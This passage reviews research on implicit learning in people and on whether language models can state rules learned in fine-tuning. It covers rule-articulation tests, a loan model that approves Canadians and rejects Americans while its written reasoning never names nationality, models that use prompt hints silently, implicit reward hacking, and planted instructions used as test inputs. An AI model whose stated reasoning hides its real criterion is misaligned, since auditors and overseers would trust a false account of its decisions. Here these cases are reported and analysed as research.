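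Because it is hard to prove that a test detects everything, Shanks and St. John recommend making the two tests as alike as possible apart from their instructions. In the serial reaction time task, for instance, experimenters can ask people to predict the next position instead of responding to it. Shanks and colleagues did this with people who had been unable to report the sequence. On average, these people predicted 5.7 of the first 10 positions correctly, compared with 2.7 for newcomers.

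In *Implicit and Explicit Knowledge Bases in Artificial Grammar Learning*, Dienes, Broadbent and Berry (1991) showed people who had learned an artificial grammar the beginning of a string, such as VXT, and asked which letters could come next. The answers were enough to account for how well people sorted whole strings as grammatical or ungrammatical. People's free descriptions of the grammar contained less of what they knew.

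Mathews and colleagues (1989) measured how much of their knowledge people could put into words. They interrupted learners during training and asked them to tell an imaginary partner how to pick out legal strings. New participants given these instructions sorted strings less well than the learners did, so the instructions had conveyed only part of what the learners knew. Most of the instructions described pairs and other short sequences. Shanks and St. John object that giving instructions is a form of free recall, so learners may have been conscious of more than they thought to mention.

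Defenders of implicit learning reply that a sensitive test such as recognition could count unconscious knowledge as conscious, since people may pick the right letter or position because it feels right, without knowing why. Perruchet, Gallego and Pacteau point out that defenders tend to rely on tests that resemble recall and critics on tests that resemble recognition. The two sides therefore disagree partly about whether knowledge includes what people can recognise or only what they can put into words.

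It is possible to demonstrate unconscious learning while meeting both requirements. Stadler (1989) repeated Lewicki's experiment with four people and asked them to predict the target's position. They got 13, 11, 11 and 11 right out of 48, where guessing would give 12. Their combined accuracy was 24% (95% interval roughly 18% to 30%), so they can have had little knowledge to draw on. Early in their review, Shanks and St. John write that Stadler's study met both requirements. Later they object that the participants received no feedback and may have forgotten what they had learned. That is possible, but the same kind of objection could be made to almost any negative result.

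### Whether people know that they know

Zoltán Dienes and colleagues proposed another approach, asking people how confident they are in each answer. Under their guessing criterion, people have unconscious knowledge if they do better than chance on answers they call guesses. Under their zero-correlation criterion, people have it if they do better than chance overall but are no more confident when right than when wrong.

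Suppose two people each sort 100 strings, and call 60 of their answers guesses and 40 sure.

| | Guesses right | Sure answers right | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | 39 of 60 (65%) | 26 of 40 (65%) | 65 |
| Carla | 30 of 60 (50%) | 35 of 40 (87.5%) | 65 |

Ben's accuracy when guessing has a standard error of √(0.25/60), or about 6.5 percentage points, so it is 2.3 standard errors above chance. His confidence is unrelated to his accuracy, so he satisfies both criteria. *Unconscious knowledge*, a survey of the field, describes people like him as lacking metaknowledge, meaning that they do not know that they know. Carla has the same total but satisfies neither criterion, because her guesses are no better than chance and she can tell when she knows the answer.

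The guessing criterion depends on what people mean by a guess. *Learning simple and complex artificial grammars* applies it to answers given with little confidence, which may reflect some faint conscious knowledge. The same paper defends the criterion by citing evidence that it separates knowledge people can use while their attention is divided from knowledge they cannot. The zero-correlation criterion relies on finding no correlation, but a small experiment can easily miss one that exists.

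Neither criterion tests whether someone can state a rule. Dienes and Scott distinguish judgement knowledge, which is knowing that a string is legal, from structural knowledge, which is knowing what makes it legal. Most English speakers are sure that "a big red ball" sounds better than "a red big ball", but few can say why. Their knowledge would not count as unconscious under either criterion, because their confidence is well founded.

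### Null results from small experiments

Researchers usually claim implicit learning when people perform above chance on a task but at chance on a test of awareness. *Underpowered samples, false negatives, and unconscious learning* (Vadillo, Konstantinidis and Shanks, 2015) examined how trustworthy the null results on awareness tests are in one popular task, contextual cueing. In this task, people search for a T among many Ls. Some displays repeat, and people gradually find the T faster in those. At the end, they try to tell the repeated displays from new ones, or to guess where a missing T would be.

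Vadillo and colleagues collected 181 such awareness tests from 73 articles. People did significantly better than chance in 21.5% of the tests, compared with the 5% or so expected if nobody had any awareness. The average effect, where they could calculate it, was 0.31 standard deviations above chance. The median test had 16 participants, which gives it about a 21% chance of detecting an effect of that size. A study would need 84 participants for an 80% chance. Journals' preference for significant results does not explain the pattern, since significant results were more common in tests with more trials, where flukes are less likely.

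Experiments that individually found no significant awareness are, taken together, evidence of awareness. *Regressive research* (Shanks, 2017) counts 67 such experiments. Their combined effect was 0.16, with a 95% interval from 0.10 to 0.22.

Vadillo and colleagues argue that an effect on awareness this small could still account for the clear gain in speed, because speed measurements usually come from hundreds of trials and awareness scores from only a few dozen. Suppose someone recognises 2 of 12 repeated displays and guesses on the other 10 and on 12 new ones. On average they will call 7 of the repeated displays (58%) and 6 of the new ones (50%) familiar. Few small experiments would detect that difference, even though the person does recognise two of the displays.

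Some researchers try to avoid the problem by selecting the participants who scored at or below chance on a test of awareness and checking whether they still got faster. Vadillo and colleagues simulated 1,000 people whose speed and recognition both depended on a single memory, plus random noise. The average gain in speed was 100 milliseconds. Among those who scored at or below chance on recognition, it was still about 70 milliseconds, because many of them had been unlucky on the recognition test. Selecting people this way would make a single conscious memory look like an unconscious one.

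In a Bayesian analysis in the same paper, however, most individual tests favoured no awareness over awareness. None of them did so strongly, while some other tests strongly favoured awareness.

### Where the dispute stands

Both sides accept that people can often do more than they can explain. Shanks and St. John write that many satisfactory experiments have demonstrated this, but they deny that it shows the original learning was unconscious.

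For contextual cueing, the critics currently have the stronger case. Meyen, Vadillo and colleagues (2023), in *No evidence for contextual cueing beyond explicit recognition*, argue that people's gain in speed reveals no more knowledge than they show when asked to recognise the displays. But *Implicit learning of social information in contextual cueing* (2026) reports three experiments in which neither people's reports nor their scores on a forced-choice test reliably predicted how much they benefited from repetition, and concludes that learning was mainly implicit. This is weak evidence, because in Vadillo's simulation the speed gain and recognition scores correlated at only about 0.3 even though both came from the same memory.

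Critics cannot prove that an above-chance score on an awareness test reflects conscious knowledge. *Learning to suppress a distractor may not be unconscious* (2022) concedes that such a score might come from a gut feeling, but argues that researchers can't treat a failed test as proof of unconscious learning and then explain away a passed one.

Better evidence for implicit learning comes from experiments in which knowing letter pairs does not help. Altmann and colleagues trained people on letter strings that followed a grammar, then played them sequences of tones, some of which followed the same grammar with a tone in place of each letter. People who had seen the letters classified about 5% more of the tone sequences correctly than people who had not. They must have learned something abstract, but as Shanks and St. John note, it could be as simple as "the first two symbols are never the same",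 which people might be able to report.

Knowlton and Squire (1996) found that patients with amnesia sorted strings about as well as other people but could not recall the chunks. This supports the view that sorting does not require conscious memories of the training strings. However, the patients may have been aware of some regularities during training and later forgotten them, an objection Shanks and St. John had already raised about studies of amnesia.

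Hayes and Broadbent (1988) seemed to find stronger evidence than a null result that people can learn rules unconsciously. Participants interacted with a simulated person whose friendliness depended on either their latest action (the immediate version) or the one before it (the delayed version). They could describe the rule well only in the immediate version. Halfway through, Hayes and Broadbent changed the rule. The change disrupted performance more in the delayed version, but when participants also had to produce random letters or digits, it disrupted the immediate version more. We would expect this if a conscious system handled the immediate version, an unconscious system handled the delayed one, and the extra task kept the conscious system busy. But Green and Shanks (1993) could not replicate the result.

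### What a claim of "follows but does not know" needs

These disputes suggest what researchers must do before they claim that a person or a model follows a rule without knowing it:

1. Establish which regularity the learner follows, using cases on which the intended rule and simpler rules give different answers. The errors deserve as much attention as the score, as Ana's show.
2. Ask about that regularity, even if it is not the intended rule, and give credit for partial knowledge.
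3. Make the test of knowledge as sensitive as the test of performance, with similar cues and enough trials. Multiple-choice tests, which researchers also give to language models, help with this. The same test should detect the rule in a learner who is known to have it, such as a person who has just read it.
4. Compare the learner with one who had no training on the rule.
5. Show that a null result could have come out otherwise. A test with 100 prompts would usually miss a digit model that recognised its rule 55% of the time.
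6. Avoid selecting learners because they scored badly on the test of knowledge, or test them again after selecting them.
7. Specify what the learner lacks. Someone may be unable to articulate a rule but able to recognise it, or may give correct answers while believing that they are guesses.

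## Made-up rules: what models say afterwards and while they reason

Researchers test whether a language model can state what it has learned by inventing a rule, training the model on examples that obey it, and looking for the rule in what the model then writes. Because the rule is made up, they know the right answer in advance, and the model is unlikely to have been trained on the rule before. Shanks and St. John require that a verbal test target the right information and be sensitive enough to detect it, and most experiments so far fall short on at least one of these requirements.

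### Ten rules that GPT-3 could follow

Sherburn and colleagues did most of their work by June 2023, so their results are for models that are now several generations old. Their dataset, ArticulateRules, has 29 rule templates. An input is usually a string of five words, such as "song rome rain snow paris", labelled True if it fits the rule and False otherwise. The templates range from "contains the word W", where W can be any word, to "contains W or W′ but not both" and "the words are in alphabetical order".

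The altered inputs used to identify a model's rule came in 15 kinds. Some had a word translated ("gato" for "cat"), and others contained a planted instruction to label the input True. Before fine-tuning, these instructions made GPT-3 give the wrong label 92.9% of the time.

GPT-3 initially labelled more than 90% of inputs correctly for only five of the 29 rules. Fine-tuning on 300 examples raised this to 20 rules, though accuracy on the alphabetical order rule only reached 57%. Sherburn and colleagues kept ten rules on which the model made no mistakes and trained it further on 500 altered inputs. It then scored above 90% on all ten, for both ordinary and altered inputs.

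However, the model had trained on those kinds of alteration. When the researchers left one kind out of training and tested the model on it, accuracy passed 90% on all ten rules for planted instructions, on six for inserted spaces, and on only three for added formatting marks, such as asterisks around a word. The learned policy was therefore close to the intended rule on ordinary inputs but matched it less reliably on some unfamiliar alterations. Two people who both follow the rule "contains the word 'dog'" might also disagree about whether a "dog" between asterisks counts.

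When asked to state the rule in its own words, the fine-tuned GPT-3 failed on all 200 problems across the ten rules. The 95% Wilson interval for its success rate is 0 to 1.9%. GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, graded the answers, and the researchers also read hundreds of them. Every wrong answer they read contradicted the labelled examples, so GPT-3 was not correctly stating a rule of its own the way people in older experiments sometimes did.

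### Recognition and practice at explaining

On the easier recognition test, GPT-3 chose between the true rule and a false one. The researchers also tried training it to answer correctly. For recognition, they trained it on eight rules and tested it on the other two. For stating the rule in its own words, they trained it on nine and tested it on the tenth.

| Rule | Recognition | Recognition after practice | Free statement after practice |
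|---|---|---|---|
| Contains W and W′ | 83.7% | 94.6% | 0% |
| Contains W and W′ in sorted order | 81.1% | 49.6% | 40% |
| Contains W at least k times | 77.3% | 97.0% | 0% |
| Contains W and a digit | 68.2% | 76.0% | 15% |
| Repeats W and contains W′ | 64.5% | 85.8% | 0% |
| Contains W | 59.7% | 95.2% | 5% |
| Ends with W | 44.2% | 57.2% | 0% |
| Starts with W | 32.4% | 74.1% | 0% |
| Does not contain W | 16.5% | 91.7% | 0% |
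| Does not start with W | 8.3% | 72.9% | 0% |

Before practice, GPT-3 recognized the rule 54% of the time on average, which is close to chance, but its scores for individual rules varied too much to be guessing. For "does not start with W", it picked the false statement more than nine times out of ten. Concealment could produce a score that far below chance, but nothing in GPT-3's training rewarded it. The model probably tended to pick statements without "not", whatever the rule was. The high scores could also come from a tendency to pick certain wordings or, as Sherburn and colleagues mention, the option most similar to the inputs. Scores for the original GPT-3 on the same questions would have helped to settle this, but they report none.

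Practice raised the average rate of recognizing the rule to 79%, but raised the rate of stating it correctly in the model's own words to only 6%. Many of the failed statements were close. For the rule "contains the word 'bat' at least 3 times", the model answered that the input repeats "bat" and contains "bat". For "contains 'oh' and 'soft'", it added that the two words come in alphabetical order. All-or-nothing grading gives no credit for these partly correct answers, though naming the right word is fairly easy when it appears repeatedly in the prompt.

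Other remedies did no better. Rewording the training explanations with GPT-4's help raised accuracy on the easiest rule from 5% to 15%, but the test had only 20 problems, so the difference could easily be chance. With worked examples of reasoning, accuracy stayed at 5%. The researchers acknowledge that they may not have tried hard enough, and that 500 explanations of only ten kinds of rule gave the model little variety to learn from.

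### Rules in the prompt and rules in the weights

These results are weaker evidence about self-knowledge than they first appear, because GPT-3 had the evidence for each rule in its prompt. Each training item was a prompt with 32 labelled inputs and one more input to label. The words changed from item to item, so one prompt might illustrate "contains 'lizard'" and the next "starts with 'bush'". GPT-3 could store a general skill of finding such patterns in its weights, but it had to get the specific word, such as "lizard", from the prompt.

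The prompts that asked GPT-3 for the rule also contained about 32 inputs labelled according to it. Sherburn and colleagues found that a person could deduce every rule in the set from 16 examples, so the question could be answered without knowing anything about GPT-3. GPT-3 could use a pattern in the prompt to label the next input but could not put the pattern into words. The experiment leaves open whether a model can report a rule that exists only in its weights.

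The same goes for GPT-4's much better result. Without fine-tuning, and with 64 labelled inputs in the prompt, it stated the rule correctly 72% of the time and recognised it every time. Under the same conditions, GPT-3 stated the rule correctly 7% of the time and Curie, a smaller relative, 1%. (Each score covers only the three rules that the model labelled best.) GPT-4 was doing induction, inferring a general rule from examples. Its answer would count as self-knowledge only if it drew on something about GPT-4 that an outside reader of the prompt lacks. If a second model read the same labelled inputs and stated the rule equally well, we would have no reason to credit GPT-4 with insight into its own workings. Sherburn and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish introspection from a likely continuation of the prompt.

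A model can state a rule quite different from the one its tester had in mind, even with the examples in view. Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025), in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, showed GPT-4 sets of objects, such as a medium blue rectangle, and told it which ones were "wudsy". GPT-4 had to state the rule and then label the next set. For 34 rules that combined features with words like "and", "or" and "not", GPT-4's last statement was equivalent to the true rule in 15 cases (44.1%). Yet 96.3% of its labels agreed with the rule it had just stated. When the true rule was "circle and blue", it ended up with "large and blue", which fitted 85% of the labels it had seen.

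A grader who compared GPT-4's statements only with the true rules would have marked 19 of the 34 as failures, including some that described GPT-4's own labels well. Loo and colleagues made the right comparison by checking each statement against the model's behaviour. They take the close agreement as evidence that the statement and the labels come from a common source. A simpler explanation is that GPT-4 wrote its rule first and then followed it. The drop in its accuracy when it had to state a rule supports this. Late in the task, it labelled 98.7% of objects correctly when it only had to label them, and 93.4% when it also had to state a rule. On 78 harder rules, which involved comparisons between objects, accuracy fell from 73.7% to 68.7%, and none of its final statements was right. Having to state a rule may have made GPT-4 follow a worse one.

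As for why fine-tuned GPT-3 failed, Sherburn and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may have done little more than add a linear classifier, which multiplies the final activations h by fixed weights w, adds a constant b and answers True if

w·h + b > 0

The model might have no way to describe such a step. They did not test this idea, but *J-Miner* (2026) offers some indirect support. It describes text classifiers, made by fine-tuning language models, whose decisions depend largely on a few internal variables. A rule based on one variable reproduced 76.7% of the decisions on average over six tasks, and a rule based on sixteen reproduced 88.8%. On five of these tasks, a single internal variable did better than a rule built from 32 words in the text (80.4% against 74.6%). A policy can thus be simple inside a network and still have no short description in terms of keywords. GPT-3's rules did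 have short descriptions, though, so this cannot fully explain why it did not state them.

### Four tasks with no room for reasoning

A better test removes the examples before it asks for the rule. Ryd and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to verbalize their internal reasoning*, did this with two models, Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b, a reasoning model from OpenAI. They trained both to answer at once, without writing any intermediate steps, on four tasks:

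- **Sorting.** The model puts four to eight numbers in increasing order.
- **Table lookup.** One table gives a number for each Greek letter and another gives a colour for each number. The model sees two letters and must name a colour. To get it right, it has to subtract the smaller number from the larger and look up the difference, but nothing in the prompt mentions subtraction.
- **Hot Square Capture.** Two pieces move one square at a time on a four-by-four board. A piece can capture only from a "hot" square, and hot and cold squares alternate like the colours of a chessboard.
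- **Chess.** The model gives the first move of a puzzle's solution.

In the lookup task, if α is 9 and δ is 4, the answer is the colour listed for their difference, 5. The tables change with every example, so the model cannot memorise answers. A model that gets new tables right must be subtracting or doing something equivalent. This is good evidence that the model uses the rule the researchers ask about.

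Hot Square Capture is a less secure test. Exactly one of any two neighbouring squares is hot, so when the pieces stand side by side, only the one on the hot square can capture. But the game has just 480 positions, and 86% of them are draws if both sides play well. A model might learn a good move for each position without learning the capture rule, and would then have no rule to report.

After training, Ryd and colleagues asked the models to justify moves they had just made. For every task except chess, they also asked the models to explain the rules in a separate conversation that showed no moves. Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was given the true rules and graded the answers.

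Accuracy rose on all four tasks, but the models' explanations for chess and Hot Square Capture did not improve, and the models invented rules. In one answer, a model claimed that a move's legality depended on the square between the start and the finish, although pieces in Hot Square Capture move only to adjacent squares. The models could state the rule only for sorting, and even there they sometimes claimed to sort numbers alphabetically. Their justifications for sorted lists scored well, but this proves little, because the sorted list was in the conversation and its order from small to large was easy to see.

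The researchers also trained both models on Hot Square Capture by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The models could write whatever they liked before choosing a move. Ryd and colleagues expected this writing to become sensible reasoning about the game, but it stayed incoherent even though both models learned to play. Before training, both models said they did not know the rules. Afterwards, Llama stated wrong rules, while gpt-oss-20b still said it didn't know them. One reader found this unsurprising, because the reward depended on the move and not on whether the model wrote that it knew the rules.

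### Guessing the rule before training

Ryd and colleagues tested a variant of the lookup task in which the model had to add the two numbers instead of subtracting them. When asked for the rules after training, the model named addition a substantial fraction of the time, but it had named addition about as often before training. What looked like a success can be explained by addition being the obvious first guess for a task described as involving two numbers and a table.

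They do not give the two rates, but made-up ones show how the control works. If the model names addition in 40 of 100 answers before training and 42 of 100 after, the gain is

0.42 − 0.40 = 0.02

with a standard error of √(0.40 × 0.60/100 + 0.42 × 0.58/100), or about 0.07. Nobody could claim that training had taught the model to state its rule. Without the earlier measurement, 42 correct answers to an open question would have looked impressive, because the number of possible rules is enormous and a score at chance would seem to be zero.

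For the same reason, subtraction is a better test than addition. If the untrained model hardly ever guesses subtraction, even a modest rate after training would be a clear increase. A tester could also train two copies of a model, one to add and one to subtract, and check whether their answers differ. If both answer "addition" equally often, their answers do not depend on which rule they learned.

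The sorting result has the same weakness. Ryd and colleagues think it's plausible that the models were guessing, since increasing order is the most obvious way to sort a list. They chose sorting as an easy baseline because they thought a model that couldn't state such a simple rule would be unlikely to state a harder one. But a simple rule is also easy to guess, so success is hard to interpret.

### How much the failures prove

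Ryd and colleagues acknowledge limits to their study. Training made the models good at narrow versions of the tasks. For example, a model that sorted lists well was notably worse at inserting a new number into a sorted list. If it learned something narrower than "sort in increasing order", it may not have had such a simple rule to describe. The tasks were also very simple, so it is risky to draw conclusions from them about whether a model could report a serious flaw in its own goals.

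Chess needed much longer training, during which the models got worse at explaining anything about the game. They tended to answer any question about chess with a move. The researchers had mixed ordinary instructions and answers into the training data to prevent this, and without them the models completely lost the ability to explain. A model that can no longer talk about chess will fail to explain a move even if it knows the reason for it.

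The subtraction task does well on the information requirement, because the researchers had good grounds to think that the models performed the step they asked about. The study is weaker on sensitivity, because the researchers asked open questions about the rules, like those that make people in artificial grammar experiments look ignorant. Multiple-choice questions might have shown that the models preferred "subtract the numbers" to "multiply the numbers" more often after training than before. It would also be useful to put the rules of Hot Square Capture in the prompt and see whether the trained model could still explain them. The study therefore shows that these two models did not volunteer their rules, but it does not show that they were unable to recognise them.

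One reader suspected that larger models or reasoning models would do much better. A researcher on the project agreed that more models were needed and pointed out that gpt-oss-20b was already a reasoning model.

### Loan decisions by nationality

*Do models say what they learn?* examines a model's reasoning while it makes decisions. Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a medium-sized chat model, played a loan officer who had to write an analysis of each application and then recommend approval or rejection. The invented applicants each had an age, gender, education, occupation, nationality, income and expenses, and all of them wanted $5,000. The hidden rule was to approve Canadians and reject Americans.

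The model learned the rule by reinforcement learning. For each applicant it wrote eight responses. A response could earn up to 1 point for the right format and a valid answer, and up to 2 more for the recommendation that the rule required. Training favours a response according to how far its reward r lies above the group's average r̄:

A = r − r̄

(The method usually also divides by the spread of the rewards.) Suppose five of the eight responses approve a Canadian and earn 3 points each, while three reject the applicant and earn 1 each. The average is 2.25, so the approvals get A = 0.75 and the rejections get A = −1.25. Training then makes every word of the approving responses, including the reasoning, more likely, and every word of the rejecting ones less likely. The reward does not depend on what the reasoning contains.

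The model learned the rule within about 150 training steps. On 2,000 new applications, about 99.5% of its decisions matched the applicant's nationality, yet it never gave nationality as a factor in its reasoning. The words "Canadian" or "American" appeared in 43.9% of responses, compared with 42.8% before training. They appeared mostly in an opening summary of the application.

In its reasoning, the model instead argued for its decision. In one pair of applications, a 65-year-old administrator earned $63,265 a year and spent $64,355. For the Canadian version, the model dismissed the shortfall as minor and called the loan small compared with the applicant's income. For the American version, it called the same shortfall a sign of financial strain and the same loan a significant portion of the income.

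The researchers note that the training method helps explain why nationality never came up. Training can only reinforce reasoning that the model already produces sometimes. If none of the eight responses cites nationality as a reason, training can't reward that reasoning, and the model can still reach the right recommendation without it.

A chat model may also have learned earlier to avoid giving nationality as a reason to refuse somebody a loan. To check this, the researchers trained models on other rules, based on gender, age, education, occupation or whether income exceeded expenses. The models learned nearly all of them. A judge model decided whether each response used the relevant attribute to justify its recommendation. For most attributes this remained fairly uncommon, even for acceptable ones like education, so learned avoidance of nationality cannot fully explain why models rarely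 cite the attribute they use. The exception was the rule that approved applicants whose income exceeded their expenses, which is a reason loan officers give in practice.

During training, a model came to cite an attribute slightly more often if the responses that cited it had tended to be right beforehand, and slightly less often if they had tended to be wrong. This is what we would expect if training simply strengthened whatever accompanied a high reward.

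The judge probably overstated how faithful the reasoning was. It read one response at a time, so it could not detect when a model treated the same fact in opposite ways across responses. For example, when the rule was to approve people who spent more than they earned, the model still discussed income and expenses at length, as it had before training. The judge counted this as citing the attribute, although the model interpreted a shortfall differently from one applicant to the next.

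### Does the written reasoning carry the decision?

Reasoning that never states the real criterion might have no effect on the decision. The researchers tested this on 1,200 responses whose reasoning did not mention nationality. They changed the applicant's nationality in the prompt, kept the old reasoning word for word, and had the model produce a new recommendation. If nationality acted directly on the recommendations, they should have changed, but about 85% stayed the same. The researchers concluded that nationality mostly affected the decision through the reasoning, even though the reasoning didn't mention it.

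One reader objected that the decision may come first. On this view, the model decides to approve as soon as it reads "Canadian", writes excuses for that decision, and then takes its final answer from the excuses because they are a convenient record of it. The excuses always matched the nationality during training, so training did not teach the model what to do when the two conflict. The reader expected the model to depend less on its reasoning after longer or more varied training.

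A researcher on the project agreed with nearly all of this. He replied that the study had only asked what a model learns naturally in this setting, and that the model did seem to store its decision reliably in its reasoning, though it could have learned to ignore the reasoning. He also ran two more tests in response to the reader. When the model could add to the old reasoning before it decided, the share of unchanged recommendations fell from 85% to 75%. In one case the model added a sentence about the applicant's fairly high income and switched from rejection to approval. When he deleted the second half of the reasoning and let the model rewrite it, about 37% of recommendations stayed the same.

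These figures favour the reader's account. Most of the reasoning in the examples ends with a verdict, such as that the applicant is likely to repay the loan on time, so when the model reads it back, the recommendation largely follows. When the verdict is removed, nationality again determines the recommendation in most cases. The written reasoning does influence the recommendation, but an auditor who read it as an explanation would identify the wrong criterion.

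The loan model failed differently from GPT-3 and the Hot Square players, because nobody asked it what rule it followed. Its instructions were to assess whether the applicant would repay, so an answer about nationality would have been off the subject. Reading its unprompted reasoning is an even less sensitive test of what the model knows than asking an open question. The researchers could have asked for the relevant information directly with a follow-up question such as "Would you have approved this person if they were American?" The study does give good grounds for the narrower conclusion that rewarding right answers need not lead a model to mention what makes them right. It covers only one model, and the researchers call it preliminary.

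### Silence in models trained to reason

Other studies of written reasoning have found similar gaps, but they seldom involve a new rule that a model learned from examples and could have reported. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, added hints about the answer to test questions. In one case, Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its answer from D to C after a hint and gave reasons that didn't mention the hint. Because the hint was in the prompt, the omission is evidence about the honesty of the model's reasoning, not about whether it can report a rule stored in its weights.

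Singhal and Kumar, in *Believe it or Not*, came closer by training a small model, Gemma 3 1B, to use such hints. What the model learned resembles a conditional rule: if the prompt contains a hint, give the answer it points to. The model got 98% of questions right with hints and 38% without them, and it never mentioned a hint in its reasoning. Singhal and Kumar set out to produce a model that exploits hints silently, so they show that a model can learn to keep its rule out of its reasoning, but not how often this happens when nobody intends it.

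*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) defines implicit reward hacking as exploiting a flaw in the reward while writing plausible reasoning that hides the exploit. The loan model also wrote plausible reasoning that hid its use of nationality, but its reward had no flaw to exploit, because the researchers had deliberately made nationality the correct criterion.

One way to check written reasoning is to see whether it leads to the answer. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026), a second model tries to predict the answer from the question and the reasoning. The loan model's reasoning would probably pass such a check easily, since it argues for the recommendation that follows. To expose the hidden rule, a tester has to compare responses to applicants who differ only in nationality.

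A model may also fail to mention a rule for reasons unrelated to that rule. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang, 2026) studies how reasoning models can stop writing out their reasoning when they are fine-tuned on ordinary questions and answers, which is the kind of data hidden-rule fine-tuning usually uses. If a reasoning model stops explaining its answers after such fine-tuning, even when they are based on a rule written in the prompt, its failure to mention the hidden rule is no evidence that it doesn't know the rule.

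## Dispositions and functions that models can name after training

GPT-3 could not state the word rules it followed, and Llama 3.1 8B did not say that it subtracted. But other models have described what they learned in fine-tuning without examples in the prompt, including arithmetic functions, a hidden city and the weights behind their choices. Some of these models are older than the ones that failed, so model progress alone does not explain the difference.

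### Functions with made-up names

Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to predict the outputs of 19 simple functions, each with a random six-letter name. A training example might apply a function called "qwyxbb" to −75 and give the output, −76. No example contained a definition. After training, the researchers asked the model what qwyxbb computes, then ran the code it gave in answer to check its outputs.

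The model defined x − 1 correctly about 65% of the time but never defined x + 5 correctly, though its answers for x + 5 were often close, such as x + 2 or x + 3. Treutlein and colleagues could not explain why the results for two such similar functions differed so much. In a separate run, the model could define functions with unusual constants, such as x + 883, so it was not just naming functions that are common in code.

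To account for lucky guesses, the researchers counted how often the model gave the same definition when they asked about other functions. A model that answered "x + 14" to every question would be right about one function but would score no better than this baseline. If a model spread its answers evenly over the 19 definitions, the baseline would be 1/19, or about 5%.

The fine-tuned model also did better than chance at picking definitions from a list and at finding an input that would produce a given output, a task that no training example had included. So it had some explicit knowledge of the easier functions, because it could state them, recognise them and use them in a new task.

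The fine-tuned model probably formed the generalisation during training, rather than recalling a few training examples when asked and working out the function on the spot. Treutlein and colleagues think the second explanation is unlikely because the original GPT-3.5 did worse overall when it had up to 200 examples in its prompt and had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

Having a name for the function may have helped. In another task, each model saw the outputs of two of five possible functions, with no names and no hint that there were two. The models learned to predict these outputs almost perfectly. When asked to pick both functions from a list, they did better than the baseline but still badly. The subtraction step that Llama failed to report also had no name.

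In the same study, GPT-3.5 was also trained on examples that gave only the distances and directions between a city labelled "City 50337" and known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away. When asked which city it was, the model gave the right answer, such as Paris, 56% of the time on average.

Both results show that fine-tuning can enable a model to state a generalisation that appears in no training example. But these generalisations are about a city ("City 50337 is Paris") and a piece of imaginary software ("qwyxbb subtracts 1"), while the digit rule is about the model's own replies. A model could be good at reporting facts about other things without being able to report facts about its own replies.

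In another task, Treutlein and colleagues trained models on coin flips in which, for example, one coin landed heads 80% of the time. The models learned a stronger bias and predicted heads more than 90% of the time. An answer of "0.8" would therefore be correct for the coin but wrong for the model's own behaviour. When the researchers rescored the models' written answers against the bias the models had actually learned, GPT-4's score went up and GPT-3.5's went down, so it is unclear whether the answers described the coin or the models' own behaviour.

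### The weights behind a choice

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, asked models directly about their own decisions. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 model, and its smaller version GPT-4o-mini to make choices on behalf of 100 characters. Macbeth, for instance, chose between condos that differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. Each attribute had a random weight w between −100 and 100, and Macbeth always took the condo with the higher score:

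score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + w₄a₄ + w₅a₅

Here a₁ to a₅ are the condo's values on the five attributes, put on a common scale. If ceiling height has a weight of −60, Macbeth prefers lower ceilings, other things being equal. The models trained on 50 choices for each character and never saw the weights.

The researchers then had the models make 50 new choices per character and calculated which weights best explained those choices. These learned weights correlated with the intended ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models to imagine making such a choice and report only how heavily they weighed each attribute.

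| Correlation between reported and learned weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, before any fine-tuning | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After training on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training in self-report | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The random weights make this a strong test because common sense can't predict them. People generally seem to like high ceilings, for example, but Macbeth was as likely to be assigned a dislike of them. The original models could only draw on common sense, and their reports had almost no relation to the learned weights. The fine-tuned models also never saw their own choices when they reported, so they could not infer the weights from those.

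The researchers trained the models further on the correct weights for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. This training also improved reports about 100 new characters, for whom the models had only their ordinary assumptions about what each would prefer. For these characters, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. According to Plunkett and colleagues, the highest correlation found for people reporting their own weights is about 0.80.

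They describe the reports as accurate and quantitative, but a correlation of 0.54 is compatible with much cruder knowledge. Suppose a model knows only whether each attribute counts for or against an option, and always reports 100 or −100. If the true weights are spread evenly between −100 and 100, their average size is 50 and their standard deviation is 57.7. With every sign right, the correlation would be

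r = 50 / 57.7 = 0.87

With 81% of the signs right, it would be (0.81 − 0.19) × 0.87, or 0.54. With about 93% right, it would be 0.74. The reports may well contain more than signs, but to show that, the researchers would have to check whether larger reported weights go with larger learned weights among attributes whose weights have the same sign.

The question named the character and all five attributes, so the model only had to supply five numbers. This is a much easier test than asking the digit model whether it follows any unusual rule. It is also a better test by the standards that Shanks and St. John set for people, because it tests for the information that drives the choices and provides the cues that were present during training.

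Plunkett and colleagues did not test how the models arrived at their reports. They mention that training on choices might, as a side effect, have created a tendency to report the right weights without the model examining anything inside itself. The models could also have learned facts about Macbeth's taste in condos, as GPT-3.5 learned facts about qwyxbb, and used those facts both to choose and to report. One way to check would be to ask what Macbeth cares about without telling the model to imagine being him.

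### An acrostic that the prompt gave away

A forum post, *A Novel Emergence of Meta-Awareness in LLM Fine-Tuning*, describes what looks like a purer case. The experimenter fine-tuned GPT-4o on ten replies, each with five lines beginning with H, E, L, L and O. No reply mentioned the pattern. In a new conversation, the experimenter asked the model what was special about its response pattern and told it to explain early. Sometimes the model stated in its second line that every line started with the next letter of "Hello".

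However, the message to the model began with "hello", and the model had already written lines starting with H and E when it named the pattern. It only had to notice that the first letters of its lines were forming a word. A reader of the post got similar answers from the original GPT-4o by greeting it with "hello" and telling it to watch the first letter of each line.

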